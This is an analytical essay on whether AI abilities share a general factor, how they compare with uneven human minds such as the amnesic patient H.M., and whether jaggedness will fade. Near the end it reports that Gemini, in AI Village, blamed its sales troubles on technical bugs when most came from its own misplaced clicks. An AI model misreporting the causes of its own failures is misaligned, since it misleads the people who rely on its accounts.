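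Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of scores rising over time. He used 19 models that all had scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then estimated the trend over time on each benchmark and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77%. A model that is unusually good at coding for its date therefore tends to be unusually good at the other subjects too.

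Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to companies specialising, for example by training some models especially for code. But the samples are very small, and the fall could also be a statistical effect. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, so the later models had less room to differ on the easier tests. When scores bunch near the maximum, small random differences make up more of the variation, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer had only four models from after September 2024 with scores on at least four of the benchmarks, too few to test whether a second factor had appeared.

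He also concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. After he subtracted the general factor from each model's scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. It in effect removes each model's own average, so the remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its average in one subject must be below it in another. With five tests of nearly equal weight, the remainders would have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs.

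Size is another reason abilities rise together, since models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to be better at most things. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it dropped to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size.

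Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and allows for scores to level off near 0% and 100%, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Allowing for the levelling-off seems to have split the factor, because an analysis that did so but ignored size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The drop in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters, but a good deal of correlation remains among models of the same size.

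That remainder could have two different causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". If the cause is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a company that improves it improves results on all of them. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but companies do that work for all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

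Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The money that companies spend on training data for particular industries is also slight evidence for it. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues offers another hint, since models that had been through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the contingent explanation is right, abilities will rise together only while companies pay to improve all of them. An ability that nobody trained or tested could stay far behind without affecting any of the correlations.

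### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index condenses a model's benchmark scores into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they first applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ( *α*(*C* − *D*) )

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

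The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model P scores 88% on an easy benchmark, model Q scores 27% on a hard one, and *α* is 1 for both benchmarks. P is then two units above the easy benchmark and Q is one unit below the hard one, but comparing them requires knowing how much harder the second benchmark is. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units more difficult. Q is therefore one unit above the easy benchmark, and P is one unit ahead of Q.

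Ho and colleagues write that their index's assumption that one number can capture a model's capabilities is "of course not the case". They wanted to see how well the simplest version would work, and it worked quite well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. The errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

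This supports ranking AI systems on one scale. It also partly answers the argument that a general word for ability isn't useful for describing AI, because knowing a model's place on the index helps people predict its score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on.

The size of the gaps between scores depends on the choice of scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the whole scale and flattening the curves to match. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix the scale by convention, setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. This gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The scale has since changed, and GPT-5's score is now 150.

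*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the sizes of gaps on the index can't be meaningfully compared. Temperature scales are also conventional, but a rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C on any of them. The index's S-shaped curve treats an improvement from 27% to 50% as equal to one from 50% to 73%, but no measurement has shown that they are equal. If each benchmark could have a curve of a different shape, the data would determine only the order of the models. Keeping only the order would lose little information, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks.

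The choice of scale can change how progress looks. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year on the index, in a fairly straight line. They also found that the formula exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) roughly converts the index into METR's time horizon, so a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. The same models therefore show steady progress on the index and exponential growth in time horizon. The index can support the claim that one model is better than another, but not that progress is speeding up or that one release was twice as big a step as the last.

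### Why people may not belong on the same scale

Suppose three successive models score (90, 10), (94, 14) and (98, 18) on two abilities, and the average adult scores (50, 90). The models' scores on the two abilities are perfectly correlated, and the first principal component accounts for all the differences among the models, so they fit a single scale perfectly. Each model scores higher than the last on both abilities, so any weighted average of the two scores ranks the models in the same order.

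All three models are still jagged, each scoring at least 40 points above the adult on the first ability and at least 72 below on the second. The newest model outranks the adult only if the first ability gets more than 60% of the weight. Adding the adult to the data changes the correlation between the two abilities from 1 to −0.97.

However many models and tests are compared, the correlation between two tests depends on how far each model's scores are from the models' average. If every model's score on one test rose by 50 points, no correlation or component would change. But whether the models are jagged depends on how their scores compare with people's, which the rise would change. A general factor among AI systems therefore can't show that they are smooth by human standards, or how close any of them is to a human level of ability.

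The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for profiling AI systems, points out that an ability nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, creates no differences between them and so never appears as a factor. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. A factor analysis of models like these would not reveal this gap.

The ADeLe Team also considers it inconsistent to say that language models are jagged and that they have only one to three underlying abilities. The three models in the example show that both can be true, because one factor describes how the models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how all of them differ from people.

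In August 2026, researchers added groups of people to a version of the Epoch index and found that no single ranking could fit both the people and the models. Most people get nearly everything right on simple visual puzzles and do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. To keep one scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. When they restored those benchmarks and used four abilities instead of one to describe each model and human group, they predicted held-back scores much more accurately.

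| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate-level science, research mathematics | above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic ability | long software and freelance tasks | about level with a skilled generalist |
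| Older question-answering | simple science and reading questions | unknown, because no leading model has taken these tests |

An average of the four rows would not describe any of them. The details are less certain than the general pattern, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases tend to improve on old ones, to get a stable answer. Even then, four of their ten runs placed people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The first row is probably out of date, since GPT-6 Astra came out the following month and scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

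Haznitrama and colleagues gave eleven people the spatial memory and card-sorting tests to compare what people and models find difficult. In the memory test, people lost points mostly by forgetting where they had looked. Their average rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models had such a record throughout, and several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one setting, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got a text description along with the picture, though the text added no information.

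Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse in roughly the same conditions as people. For the other eight, the correlation with people's performance was close to zero or negative, so some did relatively better where people struggled. The study was small, with eleven people and ten models. A general factor from 156 models accounts for 75% of the variance, but its strength did not indicate this mismatch with people.

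### Similar profiles at different heights

The scores (90, 10), (94, 14) and (98, 18) form profiles of the same shape at different heights. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) found that six real systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, also had profiles of similar shape at different heights. Two language models rated how much each of 19,535 test questions demanded of various mental abilities, which the researchers merged into eight. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how great a demand the system could meet on each ability before it started to fail.

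All six systems were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weak in planning, practical reasoning about objects, and tracking objects out of sight. On the study's logarithmic scale, they averaged 5.6 for factual knowledge and 0.3 for tracking hidden objects. The systems' overall averages ranged from about 2.6 to 3.7, so scores varied much more between abilities than between systems.

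The systems' profiles did not have exactly the same shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system, scored 4.25 for planning, one of the usual low points, while the next best scored 2.37. Scores for knowledge and language varied much less between systems. Gemini's planning score had therefore risen much further than the rest of its profile.

Results from six systems made by two companies can't establish that all AI systems have similarly shaped ability profiles. It is also uncertain how weak the systems' weakest abilities are. The systems correctly answered 46% of the questions that involved keeping track of objects, against 56% to 65% for each of the other abilities, a much smaller gap than the one in the profile. Most questions require several abilities at once, and the statistical model was least able to separate the three weakest abilities from the others.

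Prunty and colleagues did not profile any people, and they warn that a level of 4 on one ability is not equivalent to a level of 4 on another. A person's profile on this scale might also peak at factual knowledge, which would make that peak ordinary. Their result is good evidence that a few current systems resemble one another, but it does not show how much their shared profile differs from a human one.

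### What data would settle the question

To find out whether people and AI systems belong on one scale, testers would have to give both groups the same new, private questions. The tests would need to cover abilities that standard benchmarks mostly omit, such as remembering things for days. The visual questions would have to be hard enough that people don't all score near the maximum, and the scientific questions easy enough that people don't all guess. The models should come from many companies and be released within a few months of each other, so that progress over time doesn't inflate the correlations.

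The testers could then compare people and models with the same total score. If one scale fits both, a given question should be about as hard for the people as for the models. If the people get the picture questions right and the models get the science questions right, they have reached the same total through different abilities. Psychologists already use this check to find exam questions that favour one group over another. Prunty and colleagues suggest starting by giving people small selections from their 19,535 rated questions, since nobody could answer them all.

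A different kind of evidence would show why AI abilities rise together. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which models have not seen in training, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't easily tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also get more attention, which could make exceptions look more common than they are.

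An experiment would be more decisive. A company could train several copies of one model, each on a different ability such as coding or mathematics, and then test every copy on the full range of abilities. If coding practice also made a model better at tracking hidden objects, that would support the idea that the abilities share a deep common cause. If each copy improved only at what it had practised, the correlations would mostly reflect what companies had chosen to work on.

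## Whether uneven human minds are a fair comparison

Correlations among AI abilities, however strong, don't show how AI systems compare with people. Defenders of current AI often answer complaints about jaggedness by saying that humans are jagged too. Chen and colleagues, for example, cited human variety in *Nature* to argue that a general intelligence can have gaps. People's abilities are uneven, but their gaps differ from those of AI systems not only in size, so the comparison excuses AI's jaggedness less than it seems to.

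### How uneven healthy people are

Psychologists often describe human abilities with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the source of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes the model's three levels. The top level is general ability, or *g*. The middle level has about eight broad abilities, such as working memory, visual processing and reasoning about new problems. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering which items belong together.

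The psychologists behind the model disagreed about its top level. John Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that corresponded to nothing in the brain, according to *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*. John Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, but admitted it might be a "mathematical artifact". The cause of the general factor is therefore disputed in people as well as in AI.

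The correlations are well established. Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined the results of 60 articles and found an average correlation between broad abilities of 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the statistical method. Exceptions are still common. For example, if two abilities have a correlation of 0.6 and scores follow bell curves, about a quarter of people will be more than one standard deviation better at one than at the other.

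The gaps look much larger when people take many tests. *Examining the range of normal intraindividual variability in neuropsychological test performance* (Schretlen, Munro and colleagues, 2003) measured the gap between each person's highest and lowest of 32 scores in 197 adults without significant health problems. The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations, and 66% of people had a gap of more than 3. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* (Buczylowska and Petermann, 2018) found gaps of 0.47 to 5.20 standard deviations among 444 adults, using only six tests of skills such as planning and judgment.

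These gaps can occur even when scores are positively correlated. The average gap between a person's best and worst of 32 scores would be about 4.1 standard deviations if the scores were unrelated, and still about 3.3 if every pair had a correlation of 0.35. Some of the gap is also luck, since a person can misunderstand one test or guess well on another. When Schretlen and colleagues dropped everyone's highest and lowest scores, the share of people with a gap above 3 standard deviations fell from 66% to 27%.

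Even modest unevenness matters for a definition of AGI that sets a threshold for every ability. If ten abilities had the correlations that Bryan and Mayer found, only about 10% to 15% of people would score above the median on all ten.

### People on the scale used for AI

The jaggedness index proposed by Morris and colleagues can also describe a person. In their two-test example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in mathematics and visual puzzles were 3.01 human standard deviations apart, and Gemini 3 Pro's were 1.82 apart. If those two abilities correlate at 0.6 in people, about 4% of people would have a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, and fewer than one in a thousand would have a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

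By this measure, the older model was jagged in a way people almost never are, while the newer one was unusual but within the human range. Two tests are too few to rely on, and the mathematics scores came from contest entrants, not ordinary adults. Still, the calculation shows that "humans are jagged too" is a quantitative claim that testers could check for each model.

Standard deviations are limited here because they measure differences among people, nearly all of whom can do the task to some extent. Suppose people remember an average of 15 details from a story, with a standard deviation of 4. Someone two standard deviations below average remembers 7 details, which is a poor but usable memory. A person or machine that remembers nothing is less than four standard deviations below average, although the ability is missing altogether. Scatter among healthy people is therefore weak evidence about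 whether a general intelligence can lack an ability completely.

### When abilities come apart

Some people have much more uneven profiles. Many autistic people have marked strengths but find other things hard, though their profiles vary. A few people, some of them autistic, have savant skills, such as naming the weekday for almost any date, but find many everyday tasks difficult. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, often speak fluently and take a keen interest in others, but struggle to copy a simple pattern of blocks.

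Amnesia is the most useful comparison for AGI because it can nearly remove one ability on the threshold lists and leave most of the others intact. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. Epilepsy had left him unable to work, and on September 1, 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events.

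*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes H.M.'s psychological examination in April 1955. H.M. gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, though he was 29. He had talked to a doctor just before entering the room, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him. Whenever he started a new task he forgot the previous one, and he did not recognise a test when he saw it again.

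His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and the examination found no problems with perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. His memory quotient, which also has an average of 100, was 67. That score understates the loss, because the memory scale includes recalling stories immediately after hearing them. His IQ remained stable for decades. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports scores of 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 to 72.

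H.M. could still learn a few things. He got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. His family moved house five years after the operation, and after eight years there he could draw an accurate floor plan of the new house from memory.

### Would H.M. pass?

Hendrycks and colleagues test memory storage partly by asking the test-taker to name someone they met the day before. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and H.M. would almost certainly have scored zero or close to it. If he had earned full marks for everything else, his total would have been about 90%, short of the 100% that defines AGI.

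Yet H.M. seems to have kept his general intelligence after his surgery. He could still reason, hold a conversation and make jokes. If he did keep it, a mind can have general intelligence while almost entirely lacking one of the ten abilities, and requiring a minimum level of every ability is too strict.

A defender of the threshold can accept all this and keep the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, and most adults would also fall short of full marks. Failing their test wouldn't count against H.M. as a thinker, just as failing a pilot's medical wouldn't. But if a generally intelligent person can fail the test, then GPT-5's failure shows only that it doesn't match a well-educated adult at everything, not that it lacks general intelligence.

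Anyone who wants the stronger conclusion has to explain why the same gap counts against GPT-5 but not against H.M.

### Learning before the loss

H.M. had 27 years of ordinary learning before his operation. Perhaps intelligence requires the ability to form new memories while it develops, but can persist without that ability afterwards.

People with developmental amnesia provide a partial test because their hippocampus was damaged early in life, usually by a lack of oxygen around birth. In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) report that these children learned to walk, talk and read at the usual ages, but as they grew older they kept losing their belongings, failing to deliver messages and forgetting birthday parties. The largest group studied, 18 people, had an average IQ of 95.

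*Imagining fictitious and future experiences* reports that Jon, one of the best-known patients, had an IQ of 114 and went to an ordinary school even though his hippocampi were about half the normal size. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* describes another man, KA, who had memory problems from childhood after a severe lack of oxygen at birth.

| Person or group | IQ | Memory quotient |
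|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 112 | 67 |
| D.C., a doctor who had a similar operation | 122 | 70 |
| I.S., whose operation spared the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
| KA | 97 | 53 |
| 18 people with developmental amnesia (average) | 95 | 61 |

These results show that a normal IQ can develop in someone who remembers very little of what happens to them. They don't show that it can develop without any long-term learning, because people with developmental amnesia learn facts well. Jon, for example, keeps up with the news. Once, on his way to the laboratory where Elward and Vargha-Khadem work, he had to climb 171 steps at the underground station because the lift was broken. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had learned his usual routine but didn't remember climbing the steps that day.

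Even Jon's learning of facts may not be entirely normal. After watching old newsreels once, he recalled much less than two people of similar age and IQ. The review *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* also points out that the first patients with developmental amnesia still had some hippocampal tissue, though perhaps very few working cells.

So H.M.'s earlier learning matters, but it doesn't separate him from GPT-5, which also learned a great deal during training, before its store of knowledge stopped growing. In that respect GPT-5 is more like H.M. after 1953 than like Jon. If earlier learning excuses H.M.'s score of zero, it seems it should also excuse GPT-5's.

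### Needing care

H.M. depended on other people for the rest of his life. *Who Was H.M.?* (Corkin, 2013), an extract from Corkin's book about him, describes how his family, and later nursing home staff, remembered what he had eaten, which medicines he needed and whether he should take a shower.

Other cases show how much a poor memory can limit a capable person. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student who developed amnesia after brain inflammation. His verbal IQ was 116, but he had to abandon his degree. An eight-year-old boy in *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* was bright and sociable, with good general knowledge, yet he couldn't follow his teacher's instructions and fell behind at school. The severity of the memory loss also matters. One woman in Scoville and Milner's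 series, whose amnesia was milder than H.M.'s, earned her living as a domestic worker.

This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a system without memory storage would be severely limited, whatever its total score. An employer would have good reason to consider that limitation. But needing care is a poor test of intelligence, since someone with a severe physical disability may need more care than H.M. did.

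The help H.M. received also resembles the harness around a model. His family kept track of his day for him, much as a notes file does for an AI agent. A tester should therefore either let the agent use its notes and compare it with H.M. and his carers together, or compare the model and H.M. without any help.

### One gap or many

The clearest difference between GPT-5 and H.M. is that GPT-5 had more gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero not only for memory storage but also for reasoning about images, avoiding invented facts, and working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback.

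One gap can also make another more harmful, because people use their remaining abilities to compensate. Jon can usually give a sensible account of his day by reasoning from what he knows about his routine, but someone who lacked both the memory and the reasoning could not.

This is a good reason to treat H.M. and GPT-5 differently, but it depends on GPT-5's other scores. It would not apply to a later model that matched an educated adult at everything except storing new memories. People who consider H.M. generally intelligent would then find it hard to deny that the model is too, at least on the grounds of its abilities.

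### Gaps that people can predict

H.M.'s memory deficit was severe but easy to describe: it affected words, faces and tunes alike. From a one-sentence description, anyone could guess that he would forget a new neighbour's name but could still tell whether two books would fit on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra got the bookshelf question wrong, and a short description of its abilities would not have led anyone to expect that.

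Unevenness in healthy people is also fairly orderly. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* analysed 30 scores from each of 327 healthy adults. Nobody's scores were abnormally lopsided around their own average, and fewer than 5% of people had unusually many extreme scores. This is partly because psychologists choose tests that suit people. Repeating the analysis with a model's scores, measured in human standard deviations, would show whether the model's strengths and weaknesses are less orderly than a person's.

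Uneven abilities seem stranger in language models than in people partly because we are less used to them. People have known forgetful or tone-deaf friends all their lives, but most have used language models for only a few years. Someone who had grown up around only language models might find human mistakes stranger. But familiarity isn't the whole explanation, because human abilities also develop together. Nearly everyone learns to see, move and handle objects before learning algebra, so an adult who can do calculus can almost certainly count the coffee mugs in a picture. A language model learns very differently, mostly without a body, so success at calculus is a much weaker sign that it can count mugs.

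Models can also fail at a task right after succeeding at an almost identical one. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the best models sometimes got easy questions wrong even though they could answer others of the same kind. GPT-5 did much better at Haznitrama and colleagues' picture-based memory game when it also received a description that added no information. By contrast, rewording a question about yesterday's visitor would rarely have helped H.M. as much.

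People slip too, of course, and Kelly and colleagues' exam doesn't establish that they slip less often than models.

### Which human?

The result of any comparison depends on the human baseline. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are the only people in the world, and they take tests of three abilities:

| Person | Mathematics | Drawing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 45 | 85 | 55 |
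| Cal | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Best score on each test | 90 | 85 | 55 |

An AI system that scores (60, 65, 50) beats Cal on every test and never scores below the average, but it is far behind Ana, the expert, at mathematics. It falls short of all humans combined on every test, and each of the three people falls short of them on at least one.

None of the three people reaches the average on every test. Averaging cancels out individual strengths and weaknesses, so the "average adult" is more even than most real adults. A model that looks strangely uneven beside that average may be no more uneven than some individuals. Morris and colleagues use groups because they want to know whether a model's pattern of strengths differs from what is typical of people, and one person's quirks would distract from that.

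The choice of human baseline should depend on what the tester wants to know. A company replacing a programmer should compare a model with programmers. Morris and colleagues recommend expert baselines for questions about cybersecurity. Comparing a model with all humans combined tests for something closer to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid that baseline because no individual has everyone's skills.

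Because of his memory, H.M. would fail a test of general intelligence that required matching the average adult, and no one would pass a test that required matching all humans combined. Only a comparison with individuals allows for a gap like his, so it is the right baseline for asking what general intelligence can do without. It is also the easiest to abuse, because someone defending a weak system could excuse its poor memory by pointing to H.M., its poor drawing by pointing to a second person, and its poor planning by pointing to a third.

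A system might score 45 in mathematics, 40 in drawing and 45 for memory. These scores match Ben's in mathematics, Ana's in drawing and Cal's for memory. Yet all three people dominate the system, because each of them is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. To support a claim of generality, the comparison has to be with one person's whole profile.

If H.M. was generally intelligent, any system at least as good as he was at everything has broad enough abilities to qualify. GPT-5 knew more than H.M. and was better at mathematics, but it didn't match his perception or visual reasoning. H.M.'s case is good evidence that someone who forms almost no new long-term memories can still be generally intelligent if the rest of their mind works normally, but it isn't evidence that general intelligence is possible without those other abilities as well.

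## Whether the unevenness will fade as systems improve

H.M.'s memory loss was permanent, but developers can retrain a model or replace it with a better one. If every generation of models has fewer gaps than the last, a system may eventually be at least as good as people at everything. It would then count as AGI whether the term means a high place on a scale, a minimum for every ability or a region with vague edges, and the disputes between those views would matter much less. How likely such a system is depends on why the gaps exist.

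### Why some abilities lag

In her October 2025 talk, Toner gave four main reasons for jaggedness. One is that success is easier to check in some tasks than in others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. Nobody has a quick way to score a business strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail. Toner's more everyday example is planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths, their reviews and the plans of the child's friends, which is hard to turn into a reward even though it doesn't require great intellect.

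Another reason is that some jobs depend on information that is hard to put into text. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model. One of Toner's colleagues manages research money at Georgetown University, using several awkward web portals and partly outdated guidance. She has to know who can approve an exception and whether to email or phone them. A developer who built a model for her job would probably have to start again for the next university.

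Settings also differ in how hostile they are. Scientists who use AI in their own research want it to succeed, while agents on the open web and military systems face adversaries who want to trick them. Finally, some work is physical. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments, then builds new ones when they don't quite work. She doubts that an AI with no experience of this tinkering could advise him well, even over a video call. If she is right, a lack of physical experience can also limit AI in work that looks purely mental.

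These causes may not all fade at the same rate. Better ways of checking answers would help with the first, and better access to a workplace's records would help with the second. Hostility is different because attackers improve too, so a model could become harder to fool and still fail as often as before.

Developers' training choices also cause unevenness. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied training data might make a model's abilities more even, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might make them less even. They did not test either idea, but a small experiment by Bhatia shows how training data alone can produce a strange gap in a model's abilities.

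### A solver that fails the easiest puzzle

The 15 puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four grid. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to solve it:

1. Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and one that means "solved".
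2. A "teacher" program solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Each solution became a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board followed by the number of each tile the teacher moved.
3. The GPT learned to predict the next symbol in these sentences, as a language model learns to predict the next piece of text.
4. Bhatia gave it new boards and let it complete the sentences.

The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 boards, it played exactly the moves the teacher would have played. It could not have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

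Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to end the game. The model assigned its first mistakes a probability of over 97%.

This happens because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. The model had plenty of practice with nearly solved boards, because every solution passes through them at the end, but it always reached them after a long series of moves and never had to start from one.

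People learn the puzzle in the opposite order from this model. Anyone who can solve a scrambled board can also finish one that needs a single move, so human intuition about which boards are hard is badly wrong for this model.

Adding some nearly solved boards to the training data would probably fill the gap, which is encouraging for anyone who expects jaggedness to fade. But someone has to find the gap first. A tester who drew 3,000 random boards would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing even one within 20 moves of the solution. The tester would see near-perfect play and have no reason to look further.

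The experiment shows that a gap alongside a great strength needn't reflect a deep limit on what a system can learn. It doesn't show how many failures of large models have the same cause as the gap in the experiment, because those models learn from far more varied data and many also learn by trial and error.

### The case for fading

Bhatia's model had no way to find out what it was bad at and practise, but a more general learner might. People who expect jaggedness to fade often imagine a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a human remote worker does. A firm could deploy it without reorganising, and it would learn to use the firm's awkward portals on the job, as a new employee would.

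Automated AI research could speed this up. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can study whatever it still does badly and train a successor that does it better. Many copies could work on different gaps at once. Toner describes both arguments and grants that they may be right.

Tomas Pueyo expects AI's growth to outpace its jaggedness, as Mollick explains in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post on One Useful Thing. This argument doesn't require the gaps between AI's abilities to close, because human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability rises quickly. A model could remain much worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics and still run the machine better than any person.

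Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that AI has steadily caught up with people at recognising faces, using language and working out what others are thinking, even though evolution made people good at these things. AI may catch up in scientific taste and judgment too. Coey suspects that science won't be the last area where AI catches up, and that an AI might reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries while the best human could still sell more business software than it could.

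The argument from self-repair depends on a weak assumption, that a system will notice its gaps. In AI Village, a project in which models run computers and pursue goals, Google's Gemini competed to sell merchandise online. It wrote a blog post attributing its troubles to technical bugs, but most of the troubles came from its own misplaced clicks. Claude Fable 5.2, a far stronger model, didn't notice that its literature course was joyless, and METR's staff found no use for the new AI tests that models designed. Later models may be better at noticing their gaps, but so far models have been relatively weak at it.

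Automated researchers would also need to know whether a change to a model had worked. They could run thousands of checks a day on coding, but for business strategy they would have to wait as long as everyone else for results, unless they found a good substitute. Automated research might therefore improve the strongest capabilities first, widening the gap between them and the weakest before narrowing it. A discovery that helped models learn anything from very few examples would change this, because it would help even where feedback is scarce.

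### If everything arrives, but not together

In her reply, Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. She wants more attention to the order in which abilities arrive, the time between them, and how intensively people can use each one.

People can already apply AI much more intensively to some tasks than to others. According to 新智元, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop. Nobody can put a thousand agents to work on a chemist's homemade apparatus in the same way.

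The order in which AI gains abilities matters because early abilities affect who gains power and how others respond. Suppose AI becomes very good at finding ways into computer networks two years before it becomes good at defending them. Even if the two abilities end up equal, a hospital could lose its records before the defences catch up. Toner argues that if progress is jagged, people who want AI to help with safety research, biodefence or cyberdefence should push those uses now, because those abilities may otherwise lag.

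She also expects combinations of people and AI to remain useful for a long time. Coey offers a simple model of why, in which a job consists of three tasks and fails if any task fails. An AI system succeeds at the tasks 99%, 99% and 30% of the time, and a person succeeds 70%, 70% and 90% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives the AI a 29% chance of completing the whole job and the person a 44% chance. If the AI does the first two tasks and the person does the third, the chance rises to 88%.

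The gain depends on separating the tasks easily. In messy jobs, an employer may have to give either the person or the AI a whole bundle of tasks, including both those the AI does best and those it does worst. Coey expects employers to reorganise such jobs to make them easier to divide.

Coey also calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator, because by the time AI's weakest ability matches people's, its average will be far above theirs.

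### The record on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example of a gap filling is ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. All these scores are from 2026:

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | all leading models | below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
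| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The July figures come from OpenAI, and the September figures from ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100%. The 79% score comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the 70.3% from another post by the same blogger, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

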